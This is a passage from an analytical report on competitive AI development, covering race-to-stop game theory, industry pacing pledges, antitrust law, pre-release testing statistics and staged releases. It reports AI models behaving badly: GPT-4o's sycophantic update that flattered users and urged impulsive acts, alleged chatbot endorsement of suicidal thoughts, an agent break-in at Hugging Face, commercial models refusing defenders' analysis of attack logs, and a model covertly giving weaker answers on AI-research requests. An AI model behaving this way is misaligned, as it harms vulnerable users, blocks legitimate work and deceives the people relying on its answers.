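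*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes this problem with two identical firms. Each improves its technology at the same steady speed until it chooses to stop, and it can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. The leading firm's level determines the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning from what they have built.

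A firm whose rival has stopped should stop too once:

proportional gain in profit from going further ≤ hazard rate

Suppose another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3%. The firm should continue if that month carries a 2% chance of disaster, but stop if the chance is 4%. The interest rate doesn't affect the decision, because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profits.

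Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the first point where this condition holds for two equally advanced firms. Either firm can stop there knowing that the other will see it and stop too. They also prove that the leader gets at least as far as it would if its rival had stayed at its starting point. This follows from their assumption that a stronger rival gives a firm at least as much reason to improve as a weaker one does.

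In one of the paper's examples, the firms sell the same product, and better technology lowers their costs. With a constant hazard rate of 0.5, the lower limit is 0.511 units of time and the upper limit is 0.588. In the equilibrium the paper calculates, both firms go to the upper limit. By then their costs have fallen by 44% and their profits have risen by 23%, but they have run a 25% risk of disaster. The paper's formula for a joint stop implies that the firms would have done best to agree never to start. Each firm cuts its costs to beat the other, and competition passes much of the saving on to customers.

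Rivalry does more damage when a small lead wins many customers. In another example, the market grows at a rate of 0.3, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop after about 1.0 unit of time, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73% of the market, both continue to about 3.5, and the chance of disaster reaches 78%. Neither gains share, because they stay level throughout, and both would have done better if both had stopped at 1.0.

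### When a rival is slow to notice

The firms stop at the upper limit because each can see the other do it. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. In their example, the interest rate is 0.1, which suggests that a unit of time is a year, and the hazard rate is 1, so a disaster would come after a year of further development on average. Measured in years of current profit, the possible outcomes for a firm are:

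- Both stop now: 10
- Both race until disaster: 1.18
- It stops and the rival never does: 0.74

Stopping first is worth between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon the rival notices. It is worth about 9.1 if the rival takes a month on average to notice, but only 1.18, the same as racing, if the rival takes 15 years. If the rival takes any longer to notice, both firms may race until disaster because each expects the other to continue, although they could still stop if each expected the other to stop.

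Even when detection is fast, each firm would rather stop second. With a one-month delay, a firm that continues until it learns its rival has stopped gets about 9.6 instead of 9.1. Each firm therefore has a reason to hold out, but not for long, because the gain is small and both firms risk everything in the meantime. Under fairly general conditions, the distance they go past the upper limit shrinks, on average, roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

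### When a firm doubts its rival

A rational firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and divide trust into three levels, according to how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- With low trust, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at once, or they may race until disaster. Neither is willing to stop first and wait for the other to notice.
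- With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival would otherwise hold out. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance is limited. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the minimum for this level, the chance is at most 25%.

Better monitoring affects the two ways of stopping differently. A firm that stops first gains if its rival notices sooner. A firm that is supposed to stop on an agreed date, however, can more easily ignore the date and wait for proof that the other has stopped. If both do this, neither stops. In the same example, the minimum chance that the rival is rational is:

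| Average time to detect a stop | To stop on an agreed date | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 3 months | 29% | 6% |

A modest improvement in monitoring can do harm, even though a large one helps. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. If detection takes three years, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes one year, neither stopping together nor stopping first works, and both race until disaster. If it takes three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

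These minimums are low because the danger in the example is extreme. A firm has so little to lose by stopping that it will stop even if a response is unlikely. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the minimum for stopping first with three-month detection would rise from 6% to 16%.

### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, the danger comes only from developing the technology and ends when both firms stop. This fits the risk that an AI system might escape during training better than the risk that criminals might misuse one already on sale. A developer that holds back a finished system but keeps training a stronger one has not stopped in this sense. The firms also consider only their own profits, so even the stopping time that is best for both may be too late for the public.

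If the danger continues after the firms stop, a firm should instead compare the percentage growth in its profits with the increase in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the interest rate and the current hazard rate. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and another year of development would permanently raise the hazard rate by two percentage points. If the hazard rate is already 10%, the firm continues developing only if its profits would grow by more than 10%. If it is already 30%, growth of just over 5% is enough. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that already expects disaster has little future profit to protect.

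Real developers can also resume after a pause, in which case the upper limit no longer applies. The threat of resuming might lead both firms to stop earlier than they otherwise would, but it might also lead them to race past the old limit.

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race in which developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh point out that this race is static, so developers can't watch their rivals and respond. To see why this matters, suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If only one is careless, it is sure to finish first but has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so it expects 70 and the other gets nothing. If both are careless, each expects 35. Each does better by being careless whatever the other does, although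 both would be better off if both were careful.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that term to the real companies. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that the situation is different when the danger is high, because each firm then prefers to stop if the other does. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties for breaking a promise to stop, but firms with this preference may need only reliable evidence that the other has stopped.

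### One mistaken developer is enough

Even if nobody wants to race, a dangerous system can reach the public because one developer misjudges it. Suppose five developers have similar models that are all dangerous, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. To bring the chance of a release down to 10% with five developers, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2%.

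If a developer could release a model only when at least one of the other four also judged it safe, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 41% to about 8%. If the models were safe and each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting them, this rule would almost never block a release. The rule works only if the developers make independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a second opinion would add little.

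A developer can account for the unilateralist's curse without a formal rule by asking why others with similar models haven't released them. If their tests found a danger, the developer should doubt its own favorable result, but a delay caused only by a shortage of computers isn't evidence about safety. The curse matters most for open weights because nobody can withdraw them after release.

### What companies did in 2026

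At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but called an enforceable agreement "very hard". If they meant it, their companies would stop once they were sure the others would too. But a company that intended to race could safely say the same, because it would expect the condition never to be met.

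In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, according to SmarterX. They wanted a way to slow down together later that each side could verify, as Notebookcheck explains. They did not ask anyone to stop immediately.

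In September, Amodei offered a first step toward verification in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). By late November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. The evaluators could shorten the time it takes to detect a stop if they are allowed to tell rivals or the public what they find, but they can't make a rival respond.

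Anthropic's training delay shows why outside confirmation matters. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The blogger still believes Anthropic did postpone something, because its prospectus also mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A prospectus is decent evidence of a past delay, but a rival deciding whether to stop needs current information.

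Google kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece scornful of Amodei's plan. Google may have trained these models months earlier, so the releases are an imperfect sign of its pace, but they don't suggest that it was holding back. Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI develops Grok, had both publicly agreed with Amodei in September. It is unclear whether SpaceXAI or the leading Chinese developers slowed down.

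Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse the call for a slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That argument is fair for faults that hurt customers, but much weaker for harm to people who aren't customers.

Amodei relies partly on a more hopeful kind of competition, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to accept evaluators fits this account, but rivals copy a practice more readily when it requires little sacrifice. Amodei concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing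 the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile, since Anthropic leads others to race toward more capable systems as well as toward safety practices that he considers inadequate.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

In the United States, a company can legally decide on its own to pause. Agreeing with competitors to pause is riskier because the Sherman Act, the main federal competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they condemn some kinds, including most agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court might treat a joint pause this way because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

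Felstead compares several versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the others, which then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and greatest if the companies sign a formal contract to pause. Having each company sign separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The commitments and checks that make a pause credible are also evidence of an agreement.

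Safety may not be an adequate defense against an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were catastrophic and fell mainly on outsiders. But even a company that expected to win would face years of litigation and might have to pay triple damages.

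On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The complaint relies heavily on the executives' public replies to Amodei on September 12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to slowing down by agreement, as Huamani (2026) reported in a longer version of the same article.

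Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman thought the work could begin without one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worries that established companies would use the rules to keep out new ones. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

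Several current and former officials have said that companies can cooperate on safety under existing law, but it is unclear whether this includes agreeing to slow down. The officials offer the government's 2014 policy on cybersecurity as a model. That policy covers technical information about threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

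Competition lawyers disagree about how a court would treat an agreement to slow down. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer, of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about going slower when they could have worked on common safety protocols and let slower releases follow as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects such agreements. Common standards can also break the law if companies agree not to exceed them. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required.

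For now, a developer is legally safest if it sets its own conditions for stopping, applies them alone and lets outsiders confirm that it has done so. It can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan for cooperation before starting. In *Racing to Ruin*, when trust is high, it is enough for companies to see each other stop, so they would need no contract. The legal problem is greatest when trust is medium, because rational firms can then stop together on an agreed date but neither will stop first. A statute requiring every developer to pause would largely remove the problem, because developers that pause to obey the law are not conspiring.

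### The argument about China

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he thinks a complete halt is infeasible and undesirable. According to Freedom Bunker, he says American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months.

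An American developer with a seven-month lead over its Chinese rivals has room for a short pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a follower adds none until it passes the point where the leader stopped. If both sides develop at the same speed and nobody steals the leader's model, a six-week pause would still leave the Chinese developer more than five months behind. Other American companies are usually closer behind, so they are much more likely to overtake the leader during the pause.

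The pauses companies have announced may also shorten the lead by less than their length suggests. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low. The group also estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei recommended would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The forecasting model behind these estimates is uncertain, but both delays are far shorter than the American lead.

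They are also far less than the time Amodei hopes to gain. In September, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. By his estimate of the lead, American companies could not wait that long without falling behind unless China slowed down too or the gap widened. He favors talks with China and also wants to keep restrictions on exports to it. Those restrictions might preserve the lead but also make an agreement harder to reach.

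Lifland thinks safety researchers need many years, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. This plan depends on someone noticing early enough that the talks have failed. The United States would also need reliable information about Chinese research during the pause, because otherwise it could lose months of its lead before discovering that China had not slowed down.

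## Judging how much testing the schedule allows

A developer can work out in advance what its tests could show, however much time it has before a release. That depends on how rare a failure it needs to catch, how many trials it can run, and how long people need to fix what they find.

### Working back from the date

Suppose a model fails in a fraction f of conversations, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing one, they need:

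n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials, n is 2,995. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer.

| Independent trials | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Rarest failure that testers have a 95% chance of seeing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 34 |
| 500 | 39% | 1 in 167 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 334 |
| 2,995 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1 in 3,300 |

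These percentages can serve as d in the testing rule, the chance that testing finds a flaw if there is one.

After 2,995 trials without a failure, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 is still plausible. At that rate, a product that handles a million conversations a day would fail in almost 1,000 of them. That may be tolerable if the failures are wrong dates, but not if they are dangerous advice to people in a crisis.

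The formula assumes that testers recognize every failure they see. If they notice only half, they need 5,990 trials instead of 2,995. It also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a model always gives dangerous answers on one topic in 1,000. Testers who ask 30 questions on each of 100 topics have run 3,000 trials, but they have only about a 10% chance of including such a topic.

A developer can plan the tests by counting backward from the release date. Suppose there are 20 working days left. Leaders need three days to read the results and decide, engineers need five to repair what the tests find, and testers need four to check the repaired model. That leaves eight days for the first round. Six testers who each hold 30 careful conversations a day can complete 1,440 trials in that time, which gives them a 76% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure. They can complete only 720 trials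 in the retest, so if the repair didn't work, they have a 51% chance of noticing.

If management brings the release forward by ten working days, the first round of testing still fits, but only two days remain afterward. The testers find as many faults as before, but nobody has time to fix them. The developer then has to release a model with known faults or miss the new date.

Automated tests of agents can take much longer than tests of conversations. If one task lasts eight hours, 2,995 tasks take about ten days even with 100 running at once.

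### Why weeks matter as well as trials

People who misuse a model adapt their requests rather than choosing them at random. Someone who wants help with a weapon tries one approach, sees how the model responds and adjusts the next attempt. A trick that works once in 1,000 attempts today may work almost every time after somebody has refined and shared it.

Red-teamers, experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses, build each attempt on the last, so hiring ten times as many doesn't fit ten weeks of trial and error into one week. Repairs also have to happen in order. Training a model to refuse one kind of request can change its answers to others, so testers have to repeat tests the model had already passed.

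A long test period can still contain little expert testing. Fortune (2023) described the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before its March 2023 release as work on safety and ease of use, so that time included improving the model as well as testing it. Kahn, an outside expert, said she spent about 10 hours testing the model directly (*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). A developer should therefore count the hours that qualified people spend attacking a model and the rounds of repair that follow, as well as the length of the test period.

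### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the tests for catastrophic risks in its *Preparedness Framework*. According to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers compressed the tests into a week despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

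A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the team had a single week for the tests and called the timing "squeezed", but said that was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed the tests in the preceding weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

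The fallback is a better basis for judging this decision than the party. With it, OpenAI could respond to a bad result by releasing something else on the same date, so the tests were more than a formality. But the schedule left little time to analyze the results, and the preparedness team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group about this. Outsiders had to wait until August 8, twelve weeks after the launch, for OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the public report on the model's safety.

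### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide make stronger claims about that week in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that Altman moved the launch forward to get ahead of Google and so cut months of planned safety testing to one week. OpenAI's representative confirmed the length of the tests, but the Washington Post article doesn't mention Google's event as the reason for the date.

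In February 2026, a California judge coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases arise from GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs. By December 1, the number of cases had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

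Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, but they also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

The claim that hurried testing led to these deaths remains an allegation. The February order settled how the California cases would proceed but did not decide whether the plaintiffs are right. A federal judge's ruling in April was also procedural. The judge let a lawsuit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related one in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold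 the company responsible.

It would be hard to prove from the single week of testing alone that OpenAI's haste led to the harm in the coordinated cases. OpenAI hurried its tests for catastrophic risks, but these cases concern psychological harm, so a second week of the same tests would probably have made no difference to these users. OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, so someone harmed in 2025 may have used a version that didn't exist during the launch tests. The plaintiffs have a more direct argument if they can show that OpenAI should have tested for psychological harm and didn't.

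### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this "reckless". The six months included work to improve GPT-4, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much testing time OpenAI cut.

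According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, the same report included a remark that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test of a few days in 2023 would have missed them. By 2025, testers could start with the methods that had taken two months to find, so they should have caught the same dangers much sooner. But they had no such head start on dangers that appear only in a more capable model.

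The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two other complaints from the report. OpenAI had promised to check whether people could retrain its models for purposes such as making biological weapons, but had reportedly checked only older, less capable ones. It had also tested "checkpoints", unfinished versions of models that it went on developing. Both practices save time, because retraining tests need their own data and outside experts, and testing a checkpoint can start before the final model exists.

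OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson referred it to the updated *Preparedness Framework*. Automation is a fair answer to the complaint about short testing periods, since a computer can run thousands of trials overnight, but it doesn't address the complaint about retraining tests, which OpenAI had reportedly not run on its newer models at all.

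### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI soon had evidence that modest changes to a model can alter its behavior more than tests suggest. On April 24, 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, it began releasing an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

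OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off |
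| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Its leaders had to weigh favorable results against some testers' unease, and they decided to launch. The company later described that decision as "the wrong call".

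OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted only about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people may have used the faulty version.

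OpenAI said afterward that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the other results look good. This last change is probably the most important, because the testers' unease previously had little formal weight against two sets of favorable numbers. But testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a good model, and OpenAI will then delay an update unnecessarily.

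A longer trial of the same kind wouldn't have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would only have become more confident in the wrong answer. A week spent investigating why some testers felt uneasy might have been enough, because OpenAI could have written a test for sycophancy and compared the old and new versions.

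### What competition does to careful work

Anonymous complaints from one company can't show how much racing lowers quality in general. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures this effect in structural biology, where scientists compete to publish the three-dimensional shape of a protein first. A public database scores each structure on measures such as how well it fits the experimental data, and the scores don't depend on how important anyone thinks the protein is.

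Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each of about 20,000 structures, using only what researchers could have known before starting. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations attracted more competition, took less time and produced worse results than projects at the 10th.

| | Promising projects compared with unpromising ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race with another team | About 4 percentage points higher, from a base of about 6% |
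| Time from collecting the data to submitting the structure | More than two months shorter, where the average is about 21 months |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

A fall of 0.7 standard deviations would take a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

Quality could also be lower because promising proteins are harder to work on, but the results hardly changed when Hill and Stein adjusted for the proteins' size and complexity. They also looked at publicly funded groups that map many different proteins and care less about publishing first. Quality fell less steeply with a project's promise in these groups than among other scientists, as one would expect if competition were responsible. They then ran a survey experiment in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed that a project was very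 competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks.

The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap shrank to about half a standard deviation but remained clear. The difference in time fell to about six weeks and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the apparent hurry may therefore reflect which laboratories choose which projects. Teams under pressure may also skip checks without finishing much sooner, in which case the length of a schedule would be a poor guide to how careful the work was.

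The size of the effect may be different for AI. Other teams usually rework a poor protein structure and eventually recover most of the lost quality, though Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A faulty AI system can harm people before anyone repairs it, which gives a developer more reason to be careful. Still, the study makes it harder to believe that trained professionals keep their standards when a rival is close. Hill and Stein also mention a model by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan in which competition leads researchers to use smaller samples. A developer that tested on smaller samples would be less likely to see a rare failure before release.

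### Signs that the test period was too short

If testers are still finding new kinds of failure when time runs out, they probably needed longer. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate how much they have yet to find:

chance that the next trial shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of trials

Suppose testers have run 2,000 trials and found 12 kinds of failure, eight of them only once. The chance that the next trial shows a new kind is about 8 in 2,000, or 1 in 250. With thousands of conversations a day, users would probably find a new kind on the first day. If the testers had seen each of the 12 kinds several times, the estimate would be close to zero. Either way, the estimate applies only to the sort of trial the testers ran, so if they never held a long conversation with the model, it doesn't cover failures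 in long conversations.

A developer should also be worried if it:

- plans to release a different version from the one it tested
- has repaired a fault without repeating the tests
- has dropped a planned test because the data or the experts weren't ready
- has not looked into a tester's doubts
- has given decision-makers the results too late to read them properly

Leaders can check for all of these before release. Any of them could justify a delay, though often a short one, because the missing work may take only a few days. For example, the doubts about the sycophantic update called for only one new test.

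The outcome of a release is a poor guide to whether the tests were adequate. If one model in ten has a serious flaw, a developer that tests nothing will still avoid trouble nine times out of ten. It may then conclude that its short schedule was safe and shorten the next one. A careful developer can also be unlucky, since a failure with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each trial still has a 5% chance of never appearing in 2,995 trials.

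### When more time would have found nothing

More time helps little if testers would only repeat what they have already done. Running the same 200 questions every night for a month mostly shows how the model answers those questions. Even varied testing stops being useful once weeks pass without a new kind of failure, unless someone has a new method to try.

A few extra weeks of testing will not reveal harms that develop only over months of use, such as users coming to rely on a chatbot for emotional support.

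OpenAI might have gained little from more time with GPT-4o in May 2024. Employees expected the model to pass the tests for catastrophic risk, and three more weeks of those tests would probably have led to the same decision. Using that time to test the model in long conversations about loneliness, delusions and suicide might have revealed something more relevant to the later lawsuits. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a year earlier it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and had not made that use a primary focus. With a later launch date, it might well have spent the extra weeks on the tests it already had.

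## Choosing a limited release

A limited release lets a developer look for faults that only real use reveals, without exposing everyone to them. The developer can limit who uses the model, what they can do with it, or how much they can use it.

| Limit | What the developer can learn | Harm that remains possible | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected users | Where the model fails in expert hands | A recipient misuses the model, or an outsider gets in | Yes, and few people lose access |
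| Defenders first | Which weaknesses the model finds, and how fast defenders repair them | The same, and attackers can study the repairs | Yes, until wider release |
| Reduced features | How people use the remaining features and try to get around the limits | Some people succeed in getting around them | Yes |
| Rate limits | How a wide range of people use the model | Anything that takes only a few requests | Yes |
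| Hosted access before open weights | What people attempt while the developer can watch | Misuse that monitoring misses, and any misuse once the weights are out | Only until it publishes the weights |

Even a small group of selected users can produce a lot of evidence. If 50 organizations each hold 200 conversations a day with a model, they will hold 300,000 in a month, enough to catch most one-in-100,000 faults. But a group of security engineers won't show the developer how the model treats a lonely teenager, so the group has to include the kind of user the developer is worried about.

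Reducing features works best when most customers don't need the dangerous ability. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. For requests about developing leading AI models, it gave weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document, and developers noticed within hours, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. The company apologized within two days and made the restriction visible, but kept it. A hidden restriction also makes user feedback on the release less reliable, because users will report the weak answers as faults in the model.

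Restrictions can block defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, commercial models refused to analyze the attack commands in its records, as Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own machines. A developer that restricts cyber features, as OpenAI did with Astra, should therefore have a quick way to lift the restriction for defenders whose identity it has verified.

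Rate limits are useful against faults that build up with use. Microsoft's limit of five questions per conversation in 2023 made sense because its chatbot misbehaved in long conversations. Rate limits are less effective against deliberate misuse. If an attack requires 20,000 requests and each account can send 200 a day, the attack takes 100 days with one account but only two days with 50. The developer therefore has to stop people from opening many accounts, and even then a single answer may be enough to do harm.

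Hosted access helps a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights only if it lasts long enough to change the decision. The Chinese developer Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its servers on July 16, 2026, and published the weights 11 days later. That is enough time to notice an obvious fault but hardly enough to fix it and test again. A developer also can't learn from hosted use what people will do once they have retrained the model to remove its safeguards. OpenAI tested for that separately before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025.

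### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in stages in 2019. In February it published a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model in November, 264 days after announcing it.

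Between stages, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text, how well software could detect it, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already available. Readers found text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the version before it. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of evidence doesn't show whether the delay was necessary, because OpenAI would also have found none if the model had been harmless from the start.

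Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its claims without access to the model. In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) is still unsure whether the decision was a marketing gimmick but is inclined to think OpenAI was worried. By August 2019, two young researchers had trained their own model of the same size, so by the last stage OpenAI was withholding little from anyone with the skill and money to replicate the model.

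OpenAI couldn't recall weights after publishing them. Releasing the versions in stages therefore limited the risk only because each was somewhat more capable than the last, and OpenAI could have stopped before publishing the next.

### Claude Mythos Preview

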